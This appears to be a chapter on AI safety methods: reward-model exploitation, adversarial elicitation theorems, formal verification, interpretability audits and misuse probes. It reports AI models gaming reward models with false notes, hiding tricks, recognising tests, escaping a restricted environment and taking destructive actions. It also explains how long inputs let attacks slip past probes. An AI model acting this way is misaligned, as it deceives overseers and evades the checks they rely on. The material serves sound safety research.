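A statistical model can show how much damage such a search does. Suppose each of a million plans has a true value V, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner sees only a score U = V + X, where X is an independent error drawn from the same distribution, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

The highest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution is about 4.86 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is about 4.86 × √2 ≈ 6.9. The expected true value of a plan with score u is:

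E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u ÷ 2

The winner's true value is therefore about 3.4, half its score, and the rest is error. The planner still gets 71% of the 4.86 that a perfect judge would have found.

The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If every error is at least 1 and the chance that it exceeds x is 1 ÷ x², the largest error among a million plans will probably be around 1,000. True values differ by only a few points, so they hardly affect which plan scores highest.

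| Kind of error | Plans considered | Typical winning score | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | About 40 | About 0.08 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | About 1,200 | About 0.003 |

A plan picked at random has an expected true value of 0. With heavy-tailed errors, choosing from a million plans is hardly better than choosing at random, and worse than choosing from 1,000.

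Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose the errors in plans' scores are independent of the plans' true values, and someone accepts only plans that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of an accepted plan approaches the average of all plans if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values. It rises without limit if the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit.

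Their main result is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models. People compare a language model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the language model's original behaviour, hoping to keep its answers within the range where the reward model is accurate.

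Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a language model could behave normally except in one answer per 100,000, which the reward model overrates by a million points. The language model's average rating would rise by 10 points, though its answers would be no more useful. The penalty would be tiny because its behaviour had barely changed.

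They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts and ran an automated search for texts that one of the reward models would overrate. Most of the results suggested light tails, although one was ambiguous and no search can cover every possible text.

The favourable results require errors to be independent of true value as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice. For example, if a reward model makes mistakes only about mediocre answers, hard selection will pick mediocre answers with inflated scores. They suggest that some dependence of this kind explains earlier experiments in which training too hard against a reward model made the results worse.

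### Models that train or check other models

Developers use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check the main model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that many alignment methods will fail if the main model can exploit its helpers. For example, if the reward model rates notes like "confirmed with the supplier by phone" highly whether or not anyone called, training could teach the payments agent to write them when no one has.

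Gleave rated the risk by how easily the main model could exploit the helper and how much it would gain. These were subjective judgements.

| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper scores the main model's outputs during training | Medium | High | High |
| The main model learns to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| A helper checks the main model but does not train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

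Imitation is safer because the main model is trained only to match the examples, but it is unlikely to produce abilities far beyond those of the people who supplied the examples. A helper that only checks can still influence training. If a developer trains 20 versions of the payments agent and keeps the one that does best in an audit, this selection favours versions that happen to fool the auditor.

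Gleave's evidence that helpers would be exploitable included an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power beat it 97% of the time. In 2023 Gleave estimated a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. Solving it required only that nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Gleave therefore preferred to look for alignment methods that would still work with exploitable helpers.

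He was less worried about an aligned main model that outsiders could exploit, partly because a sufficiently advanced one might repair itself. That would do little for a firm whose agent has already paid a fraudster.

Critics replied in 2023 that, in training from human feedback, poor robustness mostly means that more data is needed. People keep rating new answers as the main model changes. When the main model finds a way to trick the reward model, they see the resulting answers and rate them low, and developers update the reward model. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the answers the main model currently gives, not every possible text.

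The two sides largely agreed on this for the ordinary form of the method, but disagreed about how many human ratings it would take. Suppose a reward model has 30 weaknesses. If each correction permanently repairs one, 30 corrections are enough, but if the main model can combine weaknesses and every combination needs its own correction, people would have to make more than a billion. The critics pointed out that larger models seem to learn more from each rating, which suggests that the number is closer to 30.

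Their reply works only while people can recognise a bad answer and correct it quickly enough, so it is weaker for work that the raters do not understand. A model might also learn to hide a trick instead of giving it up. One suggested remedy was to undo each round of the main model's training, update the reward model with the new ratings, and repeat the round until people approve of the result. The main model would then keep nothing it had learned from a mistaken reward, but training would take longer.

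### The inputs a system will meet

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, argues that to be safe, an AI has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable input. By dangerous inputs he means those that give it a real opportunity to act against people's wishes. Image-recognition models make strange mistakes on pictures designed to fool them, yet many are reliable enough for everyday use.

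Carlsmith was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien motives that lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful. Carlsmith accepts that the motives may be alien but questions whether catastrophe follows. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI will act strangely somewhere, but not necessarily in the situations that matter. Two honest people may define honesty slightly differently and still agree about nearly everything in daily life.

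Carlsmith also distinguishes between using a concept as a filter and maximising it. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most cat-like image possible. He thinks safe behaviour is more like recognition, because the AI only has to reject harmful options, not find the most honest action possible.

This suggests a different approach to the shutdown problem. The coffee-fetching agent resists shutdown because it maximises a score over time. Carlsmith prefers an agent that chooses each action by whether it follows the instructions. Such an agent would shut down when instructed, even though it could not follow any instructions afterwards.

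A filter can still fail if a strong planner is working against it. Suppose the planner considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the filter wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 1,000. Ten harmful plans then remain among 990,000 harmless ones. If they score no better than the others, the planner has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing one. But if doing harm raises their scores, they are likely to score highest, and the planner will probably choose one of them.

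Carlsmith recognises that an AI might refuse to lie and still find a harmful plan that involves no lie, and that the risk is greatest when it has many routes to power. He therefore wants to restrict the AI's options as well as its motives. With fewer harmful plans available, its motives do not have to filter them out as accurately. He also worries about scheming, in which an AI behaves well to mislead its developers about what it will do later. He thinks relying on the alien motives of AI systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, even though it might work.

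His argument is most convincing when nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. If someone attacks the payments agent, the inputs it actually receives will include the worst ones the attacker can find.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, such an attacker can always succeed if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it entirely, because some text will still bring it out.

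They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before the model reads anything. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad source's average score never rises above a negative number γ. The bad source must also remain distinguishable from the good one. β measures how strongly, on average, each new sentence from the bad source indicates that it came from that source rather than the good one.

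Under these assumptions, an attacker can bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero, with a text of this many sentences:

(1 ÷ β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The text works by shifting the odds towards the bad source. Suppose that source has a weight of one in a billion and β is 5. Each sentence typical of it then multiplies its odds by about e⁵, or 148. After four sentences its odds are about 1 to 2. After five they are about 72 to 1, and the model behaves almost entirely like the bad source.

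More training of the same kind helps little in this model. Making the bad source another 1,000 times rarer lengthens the attack by only about 1.4 sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one lengthens it by about the same amount. Standing instructions to behave well lengthen it in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the system's early refusals also strengthen the good source, so the attacker has to write more.

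Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Meta's language model Llama 2. They trained one copy to be disagreeable and used sentences from it to attack the ordinary version, which had been trained with human feedback. The ordinary version turned disagreeable after about three sentences. From similar experiments, they conjectured that training with human feedback might make bad behaviours rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

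The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, and real models may not divide neatly into a good source and a bad one. The disagreeable copy was only a stand-in for a bad source inside Llama 2. The theorem does not cover training that removes a behaviour completely, or methods that change a model's internal activity while it runs. It also doesn't estimate how hard it would be for a real attacker to write a suitable text. The theorem is compatible with a large rise in refusals, such as the one OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra.

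Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. That would hardly help the payments agent, because an ordinary invoice has room for more than five sentences. A list of approved payees at the bank would still block a payment to the attacker, whatever the email had made the model do.

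## What formal proofs guarantee and what they assume

A formal proof can rule out a behaviour completely, whereas training usually only makes it rarer. For a neural network, the guarantee typically has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P

A formal proof could show, for example, that a network still recognises a stop sign in every version of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 1%. Testers could try a million of these versions and miss one that fails. A proof covers all of them, including any that an attacker would pick, but it establishes nothing about other inputs or other properties.

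A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. It may find one, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lacks P), or run out of time.

### From one neuron to a network

Many networks consist of artificial neurons that each compute a weighted sum and output its positive part, which is the sum itself if it is above zero and zero otherwise. Suppose a neuron outputs the positive part of 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. A verifier can bound the output in three steps:

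1. 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. 2a − b is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. Both bounds are positive, so taking the positive part changes nothing.

The output therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the safety limit is 1.2, these steps prove that the output never exceeds it, although a and b can take infinitely many values.

These interval bounds become too loose when neurons share inputs. Suppose the network's output is N − M, where N is this neuron and M is a second neuron that outputs the positive part of a + b, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9. A verifier that uses only the two intervals must combine N's maximum with M's minimum, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But N reaches 1.1 only when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1. M is then 0.7 and the output is 0.4, which is its true maximum. If the limit is 0.5, the network is safe but the intervals fail to prove it.

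The verifier can fix this by splitting the range of a in half:

| Range of a | Highest N | Lowest M | Bound on N − M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Together the two halves prove the limit of 0.5. However, the number of cases grows very quickly with the number of inputs split. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 cases, but doing the same for all 3,072 input values of a small colour image would give more cases than there are atoms in the universe. A verifier can also split on neurons, because a neuron whose sum might be positive or negative behaves differently in each case, but thirty such neurons have about a billion combinations. The best verifiers keep track of shared inputs by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain intervals, and they split only where the bounds are still too loose.

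### What verifiers can prove about networks

An annual competition tests how many problems these methods can solve. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

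| Task of the network | Parameters (internal numbers) | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognising objects when an indoor robot's camera moves | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
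| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | About 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

When researchers first tried to verify the aircraft networks, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems are easier because only a single pixel can change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner could not settle more than a third of their problems. Today's language models are also transformers, but with billions of parameters. The two transformers in the competition had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of images correctly. A proof of this kind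 about the language model in a payments agent is therefore a long way off.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. In one of the competition's examples, such a network classified 57% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% that small changes to the image would not change the network's answer.

The results also depend on what the set X contains. In the problems about a robot's camera, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a delivery robot's camera shakes on a pavement. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, criticises robustness research for relying on narrow, artificial changes to images when the practical causes of failure are rain, fog and people altering the scene.

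X is even harder to define for language. In the competition's sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. X is a box that contains the numbers for a sentence and several paraphrases of it. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and some points inside may not correspond to any sentence. The proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers.

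Verifiers are software and can give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. Some false proofs may go unnoticed. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems and received full marks because nobody had found a counterexample. But the people who set those problems had removed any with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose a faulty verifier.

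Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. This hardly matters if the proved bound is 1.1 and the limit is 1.2, but it could if the limit is also 1.1. The organisers want every verifier to eventually write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### A verified helicopter under attack

Engineers can prove much more about conventional software, especially if they write the program and its proof together. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes one such program, seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. Its designers proved that it does exactly what its specification requires, which rules out several kinds of programming error that attackers commonly exploit. A mistake in translating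 the program into machine instructions could reintroduce such errors, so engineers can use CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. A team of professional attackers first broke into the original systems and took control remotely.

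Engineers then rebuilt the software. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they generated the code for the flight-control computer together with a list of the properties they had to prove about it. A separate mission computer communicated with the ground and directed the flight-control computer. The mission computer ran seL4, which divided it into two isolated partitions, one with all the security-critical code and the other with older, unverified software.

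The programme gave the attackers root access (full administrative control) in the rebuilt system's partition with the older software, and let them run any code they wrote. They still could not disrupt the vehicle.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under cyberattack. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the safety pilot did not touch the controls. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely. DARPA (2025) describes a final test in which the attackers failed to take over the helicopter while two test pilots were on board.

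HACMS shows that a proof completed at design time can make a system robust at runtime. The engineers did not need to predict how an attacker would get in or what code they would run, because the proof about seL4 covers every program in the other partition. The test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, since the engineers also redesigned the system. A failed attack also shows only that the people who tried it did not succeed. But the proof and the test support each other, because the proof covers attacks that nobody tried and the test could have exposed a false assumption in the proof.

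A verified microkernel can help to contain an AI model by stopping it from tampering with its guard, although none of the proofs was about an AI model. Collins Aerospace (2025) took existing software for coordinating a group of drones and ran it unmodified in an isolated compartment on top of seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware, while seL4 controlled everything that went into or out of the compartment.

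A firm could isolate its payments agent in the same way and keep the bank login and the list of approved payees in another partition. An attacker with full control of the agent could not read the login or change the list. The agent could still ask to pay an approved supplier money the firm does not owe, because isolation limits where information can go but does not check whether it is true. Likewise, if a helicopter used its camera to avoid obstacles, rogue camera software could send false pictures through a permitted channel, and the microkernel would deliver them unchanged.

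### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove how an AI system will affect the world, not just what it will output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such a proof should have three parts.

| Part | What it does | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically what each action could lead to | How the robot moves, and how nearby people and vehicles might move |
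| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The chance of hitting someone stays below a stated figure |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check | A proof that covers every situation the world model allows |

A formal proof can guarantee an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out entirely. The AI model can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each of its plans instead of the model itself. The proof is then more about the guard that checks the plans than about the model's aims.

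Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody understands ranks low. A model that human experts have fully checked ranks higher, and one derived from the laws of physics ranks higher still. A system can combine several kinds, such as an exact model of a robot's motors and a looser model of the people around it.

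No one can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should include a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier should check them all. Suppose the set contains every way of walking at up to 2 m/s. The delivery robot takes 2.2 seconds and 6 metres to stop from 5 m/s, and a person walking towards it could cover 4.4 metres in that time, so it would have to start braking when the person was 10.4 metres away. The proof doesn't depend on a theory of how pedestrians make decisions, but it fails if somebody runs, and it requires a robot that is slow or very cautious.

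### When the world differs from the model

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that always meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least:

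(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the delivery robot makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safe operation is then about 96% for an hour, but only 75% for an eight-hour day. The robot may do much better than that, since an error in the model doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Still, a useful guarantee over a long period requires an extremely accurate model, and somebody has to justify the value of ε, which may be impossible for an attack that nobody has thought of.

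Proponents of safety proofs also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so a world model accurate enough for a proof must be possible. This argument is less convincing because an AI needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through its parameters in a form that no person can check.

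Formal proofs of safety depend on assumptions about the world. Their advocates' best reply to this objection is that every safety method does. A company that tests its robot for a million kilometres assumes that the next million will be similar. The world model used in a proof at least puts such assumptions in writing, where others can challenge them. That is a good reason to write one, even though the assumptions may still be false.

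Physical attacks are a clear example of what a proof's model leaves out. A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs the program correctly. Someone who opens the delivery robot and replaces its brake controller has changed the machine the proof describes. An attacker can also try to mislead the robot without touching it, by putting a lit panel next to a traffic signal.

Engineers could try to include such events by deriving the world model from physics, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take an immense amount of computation. They add that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, also depends on facts about human cells.

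A more practical reply is to check during operation whether the world still matches the model. If the robot's brakes slow it less than the model predicts, it can stop and call for help. The design-time proof then depends on a runtime monitor, which can detect only discrepancies that show up in its data. If an attacker adds 2 metres to every distance reading, for example, the data may still fit the model well.

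### Harm is hard to specify

Even with a perfect world model, developers would still have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications become much harder to write as a system's job becomes more general. They consider a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

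Their main answer is to specify something narrower that engineers can define. A robot's specification can limit its speed near people and the force of its arm, and a specification for a medical research system can limit how dangerous a proposed molecule may be. These limits work to the extent that they cover the ways the system could do harm. A limit on force would not have helped the bus passengers in Tallinn, who fell because their driver braked for a robot.

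One way to specify a difficult concept, such as "injured" or "upset", is to have a neural network learn it and use the network inside a specification otherwise written in logic. The verifier can then prove that the system never causes what the network would label as an injury. If the network fails to recognize some injuries, the system can still injure people even though the proof is valid. A capable planner might seek out such cases, for the same reason that it exploits errors in a reward model.

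The same difficulty applies to alignment. No one can yet write "the agent has good aims" as a formula about a network's outputs. Engineers' proofs so far mostly concern robustness and isolation.

### Proofs written by AI

The work needed for a formal proof grows quickly with the size of the system. This used to be one of the strongest objections to formal proof, but it is much weaker now that AI systems write proofs of hard theorems. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small program checks every step. The same approach suits control systems, where finding a control barrier function for a robot with many joints may take a long search, but checking one is usually much easier.

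AI also makes verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to write one called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving only 56 fewer problems than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

The best-funded attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so the programme dropped its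 plan to develop specialised AI for the task and put the money into tools for writing and checking proofs.

Nora Ammann, who has since become director, set out a narrower aim for the programme in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their subjects include the containment of AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals also offered money for a team to attack the results, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). The programme is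 due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA said it made the change because of the pace of AI and the politics of gatekeepers, and did not cite a failure of the mathematics. But the programme's current work is closer to HACMS than to a proof that a powerful general-purpose AI will do no harm. This is probably a better use of its money, since engineers know how to specify that one program must not read another's memory.

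Making proofs easier to produce does not make specifications easier to get right. Suppose a firm asks an AI to write payment software and prove that it never pays an account missing from the supplier table. The checker accepts the AI's proof, but the software also updates the table whenever an email announces new bank details. An attacker poses as a supplier, emails new bank details, and receives that supplier's next payment. The theorem still holds because the attacker's account was in the table when the software paid it.

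An AI can also satisfy the checker by assuming too much. If the proof assumes that every email really comes from the supplier it names, it does not apply to the firm's actual mailbox. Ammann expects trust to shift to the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and wants tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions to examine. A famous conjecture already has an agreed statement for an AI to prove, but the firm has to write its own specification and may discover what it left out only after losing the money.

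## What interpretability can show before and during deployment

Engineers cannot yet define good aims for a model in a formula, but they may be able to look for bad ones inside it. If developers could read a model's aims and reasoning from its internal activity, they could judge the model before release without testing it in every situation. They might also catch a model that behaves well only during tests.

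Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that talking to a model is not a reliable way to find out whether it is deceptive. He compares it with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may produce some useful answers but none to rely on. He hopes instead for a "brain scan" that would probably find most serious problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further and scan it again, as a doctor does before and after treating a patient. Amodei expected such a scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

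### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one particular thing.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard method. A developer could use it to build a probe that detects planted instructions in the payments agent's email:

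1. Collect emails with and without planted instructions, and label them.
2. Run the model on each email and record the activations at one layer.
3. Find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for emails with planted instructions and low for the rest.
4. Choose a threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new email scores above it.

The score is σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose x has only two numbers, the weights are 1.5 and −2, and b is −1. An email with activations 2 and 0.5 gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which σ converts to 0.73. An email with activations 0.5 and 1 gives −2.25, which becomes 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first email raises an alarm.

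A probe takes little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. But it can learn to detect the wrong feature. If most of the planted instructions in the training emails were in capital letters, the probe might detect capital letters instead. Developers also need labelled examples, which are easy to collect for planted instructions and very hard to collect for hidden aims.

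### Turning internal activity into text

Other tools do not require developers to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, for example, separate activations into patterns that often match a recognisable concept. Researchers found more than 30 million of these patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. People still have to work out what each pattern means.

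*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in ordinary language instead. The method uses two extra copies of the model. One copy describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The researchers train both copies together and reward them when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the text showed that the model had already selected "rabbit" as the final word.

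A close reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description attributed a phrase about a white jacket to a text that did not contain it. Researchers can catch such an error by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, so they look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript would take too much computation.

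### What audits before release found

Anthropic has published the most about using these tools in release decisions. In 2025 it used them to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. This matters because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model has recognised the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes the work as influential.

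Anthropic used the text descriptions in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that there is something compromising about the engineer. In some runs where Claude did not blackmail the engineer, it wrote nothing about being tested, but the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, compared with 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations.

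The tools also helped explain known faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and researchers used the descriptions to find the training data responsible.

The audit of Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published in April 2026, found more serious behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that earlier versions of the model escaped from a restricted environment and publicised how they did it. When the model broke rules, researchers regularly found internal patterns linked to concealment and manipulation, even where its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but did not consider the remaining risk negligible, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card's alignment assessment.

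Some of this work tested causes as well as correlations, since researchers can strengthen or weaken an internal pattern and observe what the model then does. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the same audit, strengthening patterns linked to positive emotions made Mythos Preview take more destructive actions, and strengthening those linked to negative emotions made it take fewer. A developer might well have predicted the opposite from the patterns' labels alone.

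An audit can also find a problem that remains when the model is released. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This suggests that ignorance of the rules was not the cause, so restating them would probably not be enough.

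Anthropic's earlier audits, which included interpretability, evidently left the company too confident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company said it had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two relevant limitations: test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than the company expects.

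Test awareness has since increased. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of audit transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results. Developers could look for the effect by weakening the internal patterns linked to test awareness and rerunning the same tests.

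### Google's probes for Gemini

Probes have a clearer record in detecting misuse, because researchers can label harmful requests and count the errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they can look much like requests for help defending a system.

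They compared a simple probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with an improved probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request.

| Input | Error | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming requests | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
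| Attack requests inside very long inputs | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over a conversation | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests disguised with published tricks | Missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attack requests that another AI model rewrote as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long inputs because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose an attack request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every harmless token scores −1. If the input also contains 100 harmless tokens, the average is 2 and the probe raises an alarm. With 900,000 tokens of ordinary program code instead, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the attack. An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the probe, just by pasting in a lot of harmless text.

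The improved probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest, so harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute the evidence of an attack. However, a longer input has more runs that can trigger a false alarm. Another design caught every long attack but also raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long inputs. Training on long inputs also helped, but it took 22 times the resources.

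The improved probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a check by a language model. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, so that the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made slightly fewer errors overall than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, a probe with the table's error rates for short inputs would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set the threshold.

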